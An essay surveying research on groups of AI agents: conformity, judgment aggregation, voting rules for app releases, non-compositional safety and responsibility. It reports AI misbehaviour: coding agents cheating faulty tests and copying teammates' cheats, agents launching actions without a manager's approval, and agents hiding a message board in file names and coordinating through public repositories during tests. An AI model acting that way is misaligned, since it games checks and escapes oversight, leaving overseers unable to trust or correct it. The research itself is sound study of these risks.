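When *β* is large and *h* is small, a group can get stuck on the opinion its members disfavour. Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. An agent that sees an evenly divided group chooses the first opinion 69 percent of the time. But if almost everyone else supports the second opinion, the agent will probably support it too, and the group can stay about 94 percent in favour of it for a very long time. If *h* were above about 0.27, the group would always drift back to the first.

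De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction by starting groups with 95 percent of the agents on the disfavoured side, and the formula correctly separated the groups that stayed there from those that recovered. Groups could get stuck on more than 60 percent of opinion pairs for Google's Gemma 3 27B, about 60 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30 percent for GPT-5 mini. The agents saw no arguments, however, and had no memory of what they had supported before. The researchers also had to put the groups into the disfavoured state. When Gemma agents started evenly divided on one contested question about gender, they consistently settled on the side the model favoured.

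Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how coding agents influence one another. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to write code that merely satisfied the test, and to report any task they could not complete. Most of the experiments used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Seven percent of its agents cheated when working alone. When agents could open a file showing that the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent when the file showed only honest work.

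Rejecting the cheat did not stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat also cheated. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. On one problem, 44 percent of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. On another problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

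Some of the difference in cheating between lone agents and teams came from the instructions rather than from teammates. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the shared file was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the teams' instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents who received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty file and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68. If a study had added teammates and changed the instructions at the same time, the effect of the instructions would have been wrongly attributed to the group.

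It is also unclear how much of the copying was social. All 84 agents copied a cheat that the file attributed to a teammate, but 72 of 84 also copied the same cheat when the file presented it as their own earlier attempt. Much of the effect may come from seeing a method that works. The model also matters, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat.

In most of these experiments, Vaid wrote the shared file in advance, so each agent in effect worked alone with a record of its teammates' actions. An agent could behave very differently with this record than with an empty one. Testing members one at a time can therefore help predict how a group will behave, as long as each test includes the messages and files the member will encounter at work.

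Estimates of how readily models conform vary widely with the test. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), models that reliably solved a task alone went along with the group 10.4 percent of the time. The psychologist Solomon Asch found a rate of 32 percent among people facing a unanimous group. Each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), between 55 and 65 percent of agents conformed, whether the group had 10 members or 40, but their instructions asked them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model tested conformed, mainly to answers close to its own, and that five peers often swayed a model as much as ten did. The findings on group size in the last two papers do not contradict the size effects that Flint and colleagues found,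 which built up over many rounds of pairwise encounters.

Influence also matters if one agent decides for the group. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had an agent give the final answer to a question after reading the answers of five others. Formally this is a dictatorship, but the deciding agent's judgments depended on its peers. Most models withstood one or two peers instructed to argue for a wrong answer, but their accuracy fell sharply when three of the five argued for it. Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10 percent when all five did. Five honest peers generally maintained or slightly improved the deciding agent's accuracy.

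### When discussion improves judgment

The same openness to influence can make a group better than its members. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, formed groups of three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model answered alone, then the three exchanged short messages until they agreed. The models estimated the number of disks in a jar, reviewed conference papers, looked for sabotage in records of an AI agent's work, and forecast the 2026 football World Cup.

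In all four tasks, the groups' agreed answers were more accurate on average than the mean of the three models' first answers. Deliberation improved the assessment of 19 of the 25 records that contained sabotage. On 44 World Cup questions, the groups' forecasts were about as accurate as the prices on a real-money prediction market, although the models' training data ended before the tournament draw.

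The improvement depended on having different models. Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from discussion in the two tasks where Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues tried them. In three of the four tasks, one model's averaged answers were more accurate than the mixed group's. That model was Google's for the jar and football tasks and Anthropic's for the papers, so nobody could have known in advance which one to trust.

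Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also found that diversity affects whether discussion helps. Panels of AI judges read a debate between two other models about a scientific topic and decided which side was right. Some judges had a true general belief about the topic in their instructions, and others had a false one. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels that mixed models and personas from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. Among seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 percent, which could be due to chance.

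Requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 percent, while majority voting without discussion scored 53.8 percent. Under this requirement, 53.8 percent of the judges in the minority changed their answers, compared with 5.1 percent of those in the majority. Judges in panels of copies gave up a correct minority view more often than an incorrect one, while judges in mixed panels did the opposite.

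Agreement among AI agents is weak evidence that any of them has found a good argument. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), one round of debate removed almost all disagreement from a panel, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous. Most of the change came from giving the agents a second try and showing them the others' answers, and the arguments added little. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the internal representations of four models whose agents had yielded to a unanimous majority. In three of the models, some agents still represented the premise behind their original answer, so members' statements after a discussion may overstate their agreement.

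If members influenced one another in discussion until they all held the same consistent set of judgments, majority voting could not produce a contradiction like the one in the discursive dilemma, whether or not those judgments were right. Agreement on the conclusion alone would not rule this out, as the case of the three workers shows.

### The experiment that is missing

Most AI teams in research never have to answer logically connected questions. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) found that most systems seek a single solution to a task and choose it by majority vote, consensus or a judge's decision.

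*Reasoning Jury* (2026) studies a setup closer to that of the theorems. Panels of models look for defects in another model's reasoning, and the study compares several ways of combining their findings. Majority voting on the jurors' separate claims was the most precise method but found only 38 to 63 percent of the real defects. The doctrinal paradox could be part of the reason. If three jurors each find a different defect, all three judge the reasoning faulty, but a majority rejects each defect. However, the study scores the methods by accuracy, not by whether the panel's findings are consistent with its verdict.

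| Study | The group compared with | Main source of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | One agent doing the whole task | Division of labour, and objections that went unheard |
| Sheshanarayana and Magar | One agent deciding alone | Explicit criteria, division of labour and uneven weighing |
| Flint and colleagues | An agent's choice before any encounter | Influence |
| De Marzo and colleagues | The model's own bias | Influence |
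| Vaid | Agents alone or with an empty record | Influence, and one sentence of instructions |
| Ko and colleagues | The deciding agent without peers | Influence |
| Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues | The average of the members' first answers | Influence |
| Carro and colleagues | The panel's judgments before discussion | Influence |
| *Reasoning Jury* | Other ways of combining the same findings | Aggregation |

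No published experiment seems to have asked a panel of models to vote on premises and on the conclusion that depends on them, then counted how often the majority verdicts were inconsistent. So there is no direct evidence about how often AI organizations face the discursive dilemma.

Such an experiment would not be difficult. It could use the requests in *DiscernBench* and a rule that the agents should cooperate if and only if a request breaks no policy, hides no harm and needs no oversight. For each request, three agents would privately judge whether each condition holds and whether to cooperate. The researchers would first check how many agents contradicted themselves, because the theorems assume that each member is consistent. They would then apply majority voting, premise-based voting and conclusion-based voting to the same recorded answers, so any difference between the results would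 come only from the aggregation method.

Two further rounds would measure the other causes. In the first, the agents could discuss the request and vote again, and the change in their individual answers would show the effect of influence. In the second, three fresh agents could each answer just one of the questions, and the result would show the effect of division of labour. If the models, requests and wording stayed the same throughout, the researchers could say how much of the gap between an organization and its members each cause explains.

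How often a panel's majorities contradict one another would depend heavily on its composition. With two premises and three agents that answer independently and with the same probabilities, contradictions can occur in at most 22 percent of cases. Copies of one model may give nearly identical answers, which would bring the figure close to zero. In a mixed panel, contradictions could occur in almost every case if one model habitually doubts the first premise, another doubts the second, and the third accepts both. The mixed panels that gain most from discussion may therefore also be the most exposed to the dilemma. If contradictions occurred in only 1 percent of cases, a study of 300 cases would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

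Such a panel would often rely on inductive reasoning, which the general theorem arguably does not cover. Nagai and Ono point to Wen's result that impossibilities like Dietrich and List's persist in non-monotonic logics, which allow for such reasoning. It is an empirical question whether the contradictions would be common enough to affect what the organization does, and the answer could differ between a panel that decides one request at a time and one that must keep hundreds of related decisions consistent.

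## Specifying the goals of an organization that contains AI systems

Suppose that a company gives three AI agents the job of deciding whether to release each new version of its payments app. All three have the same goal, which is to release a version if and only if it is secure, lawful and reliable. They examine the latest version separately and reach these judgments:

| | Secure? | Lawful? | Reliable? | Release? |
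|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Agent 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company counts the votes on each condition and releases any version that passes all three, it releases this one, although every agent would have held it back. The votes form the same pattern as those of the workers deciding about their pay rise. Unlike the workers' firm, the company could write its members' goals, but better goals would not have helped, because the agents already share the right one. They disagree about the facts, and their goal does not determine how to combine their views. Another company could use the same agents, let them vote only on release, and hold the version back. An observer who knew only what each company released might conclude that the first company cared less about defects.

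The release may be the right decision. Suppose that each agent judges each condition correctly 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, and that each condition was as likely to hold as to fail beforehand. A two-to-one vote that a condition holds then makes it 90 percent likely to hold, so the chance that all three hold is 0.9³, or about 73 percent. An agent that knows only its own judgments, two for and one against, puts that chance at 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 8 percent. Each agent is therefore right to object given what it knows, even though the version is probably sound given all their judgments. Whether 73 percent is enough depends on how much harm a bad release would do, which the agents' goal leaves out.

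Under the same assumption about accuracy, the voting rule determines which mistakes the company makes:

| Rule | Chance of releasing a sound version | Chance of releasing a version with one defect |
|---|---|---|
| A majority must accept each condition | 91.8% | 2.6% |
| A majority must favour release | 81.9% | 1.9% |
| Every agent must favour release | 38.7% | 0.05% |

A company that loses little from a bad release has reason to vote on the conditions. A company whose app could empty its customers' accounts might accept the delays that come with requiring unanimity.

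### What the designers have to settle

To determine what the organization will do, its designers have to settle at least six things besides the members' goals:

- the agenda, meaning the propositions on which the agents vote and which of them count as conditions
- the rule that turns the votes into the organization's judgments
- the order in which the agents take the questions and hear one another
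- what happens when a vote is tied
- who may reopen a judgment that the organization has already made
- who acts on the judgments, and whether they may depart from them

Changing the agenda alone can reverse the decision about the app. If the company merges two conditions into one, "lawful and reliable", only Agent 1 accepts the merged condition. It fails by two votes to one, and the company holds the version back. No agent has changed its mind, and the app must meet the same requirements under either list of conditions.

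Agendas matter as much when the judgments are numbers. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, include combining the inputs of several AI agents among the problems they study. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. The median estimates are 106,000 euros, 26 million workers and 2,900 billion euros, but the first two figures imply a GDP of 2,756 billion. The panel can restore consistency by taking medians for two of the quantities and calculating the third. Using the medians for output per worker and the number of workers gives a GDP of 2,756 billion. Using the medians for GDP and the number of workers keeps GDP at 2,900 billion but raises output per worker to about 111,500 euros. Dietrich and List warn that in a complex system such as an economy, there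 may be no clear way to tell which quantities are basic.

They also prove an impossibility theorem for such cases. It applies whenever three or more quantities constrain one another in a way that does not reduce to constraints between pairs. No rule can then satisfy universal domain, anonymity and independence, always give consistent results, treat any two competing views alike, and keep its result when another member comes to agree with it.

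The order of questions can matter even when it does not change the decision about release. If the company votes on release first, it rejects the version. If it then accepts that the version is secure and lawful, it has to conclude that the version is unreliable. Its engineers will spend the next month on reliability, even though two of the three agents think the version is reliable. If security had come last, they would have spent the month on security.

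The order in which agents speak can change the decision. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, had four agents judge invented credit applications in the roles of regulator, data scientist, risk manager and consumer advocate. Each agent read the earlier opinions, and the last one decided. Across the 24 possible orders, the approval rate varied by at least 28 percentage points with a small model and at least 14 with a 70-billion-parameter model. The approval rate was lowest when the risk manager went first.

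When the four agents judged independently, their order no longer mattered, but another agent then had to combine their opinions. With the smallest model in every role, this arrangement approved about 98 percent of applications, including 95 percent of those from people with low credit ratings. So instructing a model to weigh the opinions does not specify the rule for combining them.

An organization can break ties differently for different propositions. If four agents split evenly on whether the app is secure, the cautious default is that it is not, and if they split evenly on whether to warn customers about a flaw, the cautious default is to warn them. Such defaults violate neutrality, which requires the same rule for every proposition, but most people would accept caution as a reason to do so.

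An organization should allow its judgments to be reopened, but within limits. Suppose a customer reports a security flaw a week after an app is released. If nobody may reopen the judgment that the app is secure, the organization has to ignore the report or contradict itself. But if any agent may reopen any judgment at any time, a single agent can block every release by repeatedly asking for another vote.

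Finally, a vote has no effect until someone carries it out. If the agent that publishes the app treats the vote as advice, the organization's conduct depends on that agent's judgment, regardless of the rule.

### When safety does not compose

AI safety researchers say that a property composes if a group has it whenever all its members do. Shen and colleagues concluded from their teams of agents that "alignment does not compose by default". Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, extends the claim to other properties and adds that a group can have dangerous capabilities that none of its members has. In one of Anderson's cases, a hacking group used some Claude agents to break an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and others to carry them out.

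However, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that the experiments use different notions of alignment, and that none of them establishes that the members were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Bad behavior by a group of slightly misaligned agents does not show that perfectly aligned agents can form a misaligned group.

The payments app provides a logical example that fills this gap. Suppose each agent always finds some fault with a defective version, though not always the real one. Then no agent judging alone would release a defective version. Now suppose the only defect is in security. Agent 1 objects to it, Agent 2 wrongly objects to the version's lawfulness, and Agent 3 wrongly objects to its reliability. If the company votes on each condition, it releases an insecure app. Voting on release instead would block every defective version, because no agent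 ever favours one.

Voting on the conditions preserves a different property, soundness. If no agent accepts a false condition, no majority does either, so every version that passes is sound. The same three agents can therefore be safe under one rule and unsafe under another. When the rule is explicit, the designers can often prove which properties carry over from the agents to the group.

*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves that corrigibility, an AI agent's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off, also may not carry over from individual agents to a group. In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign. Each can launch its campaign, hold it for a manager's approval, or scrap it. Both want the firm to make money, but each expects its own campaign to do well and the other's to do badly. The manager knows the true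 value of each campaign and usually makes the better choice.

Each agent slightly prefers to wait if the other campaign is off, expecting a payoff of 0.49 from waiting and 0.48 from launching. If the other agent launches, waiting lets the manager run only that agent's campaign, which the waiting agent expects to lose money. Launching too would split the budget between the two campaigns. The agent expects −0.10 from launching and −0.18 from waiting, so it launches. The other agent reasons the same way, and both launch without approval.

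As with the app, the agents share a goal and disagree about the facts. The numbers in the example are close to a threshold, since an agent that expected slightly more than 0.5 from its own campaign would launch even if it were alone. Agrawal and colleagues also prove that corrigibility composes when the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values. They report failures under many other ways of combining the values.

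Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, makes a simpler point about capabilities. If a forbidden result requires two capabilities, two agents that each have one of them can produce it together, though neither can alone. For instance, one agent might be able to read customers' records and another to send files outside the company. Spera holds a provisional patent on a method for checking such combinations and acknowledges that computer security researchers have studied the problem for decades.

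Bajaj and colleagues draw the strongest conclusion, but they go too far in saying that safety depends mainly on how agents interact and not on how well developers have aligned each one. In the consultancy tasks of Shen and colleagues, a newer model nearly closed the ethics gap between teams and lone agents. Better members help, but the rule that combines their judgments still needs to be examined.

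### Computing the organization's decisions

The theorems do not imply that nobody can predict what such an organization will do. *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* comes close to this conclusion by inferring from Arrow's theorem that there is no optimal way for AI teams to decide. That does not follow, because Arrow's theorem does not compare the rules that violate at least one of its conditions. When a question has a correct answer, designers can compare rules by how often they produce it, as in the table of release rules.

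The theorems also assume an aggregation rule, which makes the organization's judgments predictable in principle. Before the company releases anything, its designers can use a short program to list all 512 possible profiles and check them for unwanted results. Under voting by condition, they would find six profiles, as in the workers' firm, in which the company releases a version that all three agents oppose. They could then add an exception that blocks release when every agent objects. The exception would need a further instruction, such as requiring the agents to examine the three conditions again, because the organization would still accept that the version is secure, lawful and reliable.

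Predicting a particular decision requires knowing each agent's whole judgment set. If the company records only that all three agents opposed release, 343 profiles fit the record, and six of them lead to a release. Sheshanarayana and Magar accordingly recommend that tests of AI groups examine how intermediate judgments spread, disappear or gain unequal weight before a decision, as well as whether the final answer is correct.

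This method of prediction fails in three situations. One is informal discussion, in which agents change their judgments in ways that the rule does not describe. Designers may not know that one is taking place. Anderson recounts that OpenAI agents attacking the company Hugging Face during a security test in 2026 used file names in a software store to set up a hidden message board. The UK's AI Security Institute found that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs. Neither would have appeared in a record of the official votes.

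A change of members can also change the organization's decisions. If the company replaces Agent 3 with a copy of Agent 1, two agents now reject the claim that the app is secure, and the company does not release the version. Its rule and goal are the same, but its earlier judgments no longer predict its decision. An organization whose agents can recruit other agents is always changing in this way, so its specification should also include rules for who may add or replace members.

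The last is misreporting. Agent 1 could block the release by voting against a condition that it accepts. Anyone with the actual votes can still compute the result, but someone who predicts the votes from the agents' private answers will get the result wrong. Even an honest agent may answer the same question differently on different occasions, because language models choose their words partly at random.

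Prediction is also limited when agents can run programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program ever finishes, a dangerous one. Predicting whether this agent will do harm requires predicting whether the harmless program will finish, and no general method can do that for every program. The question is answerable in principle for real systems because their memory is limited, but the computation required can grow exponentially with the length of the agent's memory.

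These results concern the worst case for a single agent, so they do not depend on voting. Franco and Gershenson suggest settling for weaker guarantees, such as a low probability that a task from the agent's ordinary use leads to danger within a given number of steps, but they add that such a guarantee offers little protection against a malicious user. A company can therefore compute exactly when its agents will vote for a release and still be unable to verify what the agent carrying it out might run.

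### Copies of one model

A company could try to avoid disagreement by using three copies of the same model. If the copies always give the same judgments, majority voting cannot produce a contradiction, and all the rules in the table give the same result. But the three copies together are no more accurate than one. With the same 90 percent accuracy on each condition, they would release 72.9 percent of sound versions and 8.1 percent of versions with one defect. Three independent agents with that accuracy, voting on each condition, would release 91.8 percent and 2.6 percent.

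Copies of a model rarely agree on everything, but adding more of them to a panel makes its judgments more reliable only up to a point. Dietrich and List prove that when shared evidence or other common influences sometimes mislead the members, the median judgment of a larger group is still more reliable on questions where members tend to be competent, but its reliability typically levels off below certainty. If 5 percent of versions have a flaw that leads most copies to the wrong answer, even a very large panel will be wrong about nearly all of those versions.

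*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) treats it as established that agents built on the same model may fail together. In the credit experiment, agents using the largest models agreed more than 99.9 percent of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1 percent of errors, which suggests that copies of a model may do little to correct one another. Some of this agreement came from influence, because each agent had read the earlier opinions.

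Anderson therefore recommends monitoring an AI agent with a different model, preferably from a different family. The same advice applies to a panel that checks an app, although a mixed panel is also more likely to face the dilemma.

### Who answers for the release

When a company releases a harmful app that all its agents opposed, it is not obvious whom to blame. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List compares this kind of problem in companies and in AI systems. Both can be agents in the sense of *Group Agency*. List suggests that a group agent is in effect an AI system whose hardware is people and their relations instead of electronics.

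Organizations and AI systems can both leave a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for more responsibility than the individuals involved can bear. List borrows Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company careless from top to bottom, but the courts held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed adequate.

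On List's account, people bear responsibility for what a company or an AI system does only if they knowingly enacted it, authorized it, or designed the organization or system that did it. If software published the app automatically, nobody may have knowingly enacted the release. But a manager authorized it by putting the agents in charge, and someone designed the procedure, choosing to count votes on each condition, which determined the outcome. The designers could not claim that the result was unforeseeable, because they could have listed all 512 profiles in advance. They would have a better excuse if the agents had decided through an open discussion whose outcome nobody could have predicted, although List doubts that unpredictability alone absolves anyone.

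To close the remaining gaps, List proposes that regulators should allow autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems, or their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible. A system is fit if it can make moral judgments about its choices and respond to them, has the information it needs, and controls what it does. List makes the same proposal for powerful companies. If an AI system cannot meet this standard, its owners could be strictly liable, meaning they pay for any harm it does even if they were not at fault.

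Philosophers who deny that machines or groups can bear responsibility can still accept strict liability, because it requires only that someone pay. It would also give the company a reason to examine its voting rule before a bad release, whoever is morally to blame.

List notes that the impossibility theorems help to show that a group's agency does not reduce to that of its members, and that no similar theorem covers an AI system and the people who build it. List thinks none is needed, since designers influence what a system believes and wants but their own attitudes do not determine it. An organization with AI members involves both relations. Its designers are outside it and only influence it, while its decisions combine its members' judgments, and the theorems apply to that combination whether the members are people or software.

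Many organizations that contain AI systems will also include people. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) studies a case in which the people make the decision. In the experiment, 138 groups of three people chose whom to hire, and each person had information that the others lacked. In some groups, a language model intervened in the discussion, either with individuals or with the whole group, while other groups had no model. A facilitator like this has no vote, but it can affect which facts people mention and in what order. A specification for a mixed group should therefore cover how its AI systems may intervene in discussions, as well as whether they may vote.

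### Agents made of agents

The company's panel might belong to a larger organization, and each agent on it might direct agents of its own. AI safety researchers have called for a mathematical theory of such nested agents, sometimes called hierarchical agency. They hope it would do for nested agents what game theory did for conflict and cooperation. The theory would represent a company and its employees as the same kind of mathematical object and allow each level its own beliefs and goals, including goals about the other levels, such as a company's wish for loyal staff.

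Some critics of the emphasis on hierarchy prefer to speak of coalitions, because the parts of a coalition are usually coalitions too, whereas the layers of a hierarchy may do quite different things. Others think the theory of single agents has to come first, and that the most useful question is when several agents can be treated as a single agent.

One way to make that question precise is to say that a group can be attributed a goal if some set of beliefs and values would make its action uniquely the best one available. Suppose two agents each flip a fair coin to decide what to do. The pair fails this test, because choosing randomly among options is never better than choosing the best of them. Yet each agent might pass on its own, if it believes that its opponent would anticipate and exploit any definite choice. In that case, by this test, the members have goals but the group doesn't.

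Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer a theory that represents agents at every level in the same way. An agent is a probability distribution over outcomes, which represents both what it expects and what it aims at. A group combines its members' distributions by logarithmic pooling, and the result is another agent. A member benefits from joining if the log-probability it assigns to outcomes is higher on average when they are drawn from the group's distribution than when they are drawn from its own.

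With only two possible outcomes, two members that disagree can never both benefit from pooling. The pooled probability of "release" lies between theirs, so pooling raises the lower probability and reduces the higher one. The member with the lower probability benefits only if it thinks release more likely than not, and the member with the higher probability benefits only if it thinks release less likely than not. These conditions cannot both hold, because the first member thinks release less likely than the second does.

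With three outcomes, both agents can benefit. Suppose each gives 60 percent to a small trial of the app. One gives nearly all the rest to a full release and 0.01 percent to cancellation, and the other does the reverse. With equal weights, the pool gives the trial about 98 percent, and each agent's average log-probability rises from −0.67 to −0.60. Linear pooling would leave the trial at 60 percent, and Lee and colleagues prove that linear pooling can never benefit one member without harming another.

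Some of their results limit what anyone can learn about an organization by looking at only one level of it. A department may benefit from joining a company while a team inside the department loses. For some sets of agents, no choice of weights lets every agent benefit from combining. Any agent could result from pooling any one of many different sets of members, so its behaviour does not reveal who its members are.

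The theory's main weakness as an account of goals is that it treats expecting an outcome as favouring it, whereas a forecaster can give a storm a 90 percent chance without wanting one. Lee and colleagues present the theory as an idealized baseline, not a description of the parts of any actual model.

The theory uses logarithmic pooling, so it also leaves the choice of agenda to the designers. Suppose that each of the three agents that examined the app gives 90 percent to the conditions it accepts and 10 percent to the one it rejects, and treats the conditions as independent. If the agents pool only their probabilities that the app meets all three conditions, the result is 8 percent, the same as each agent's own probability. If they pool their probabilities for all eight combinations of answers, each condition gets about 68 percent, and the probability that all three hold is 31 percent.
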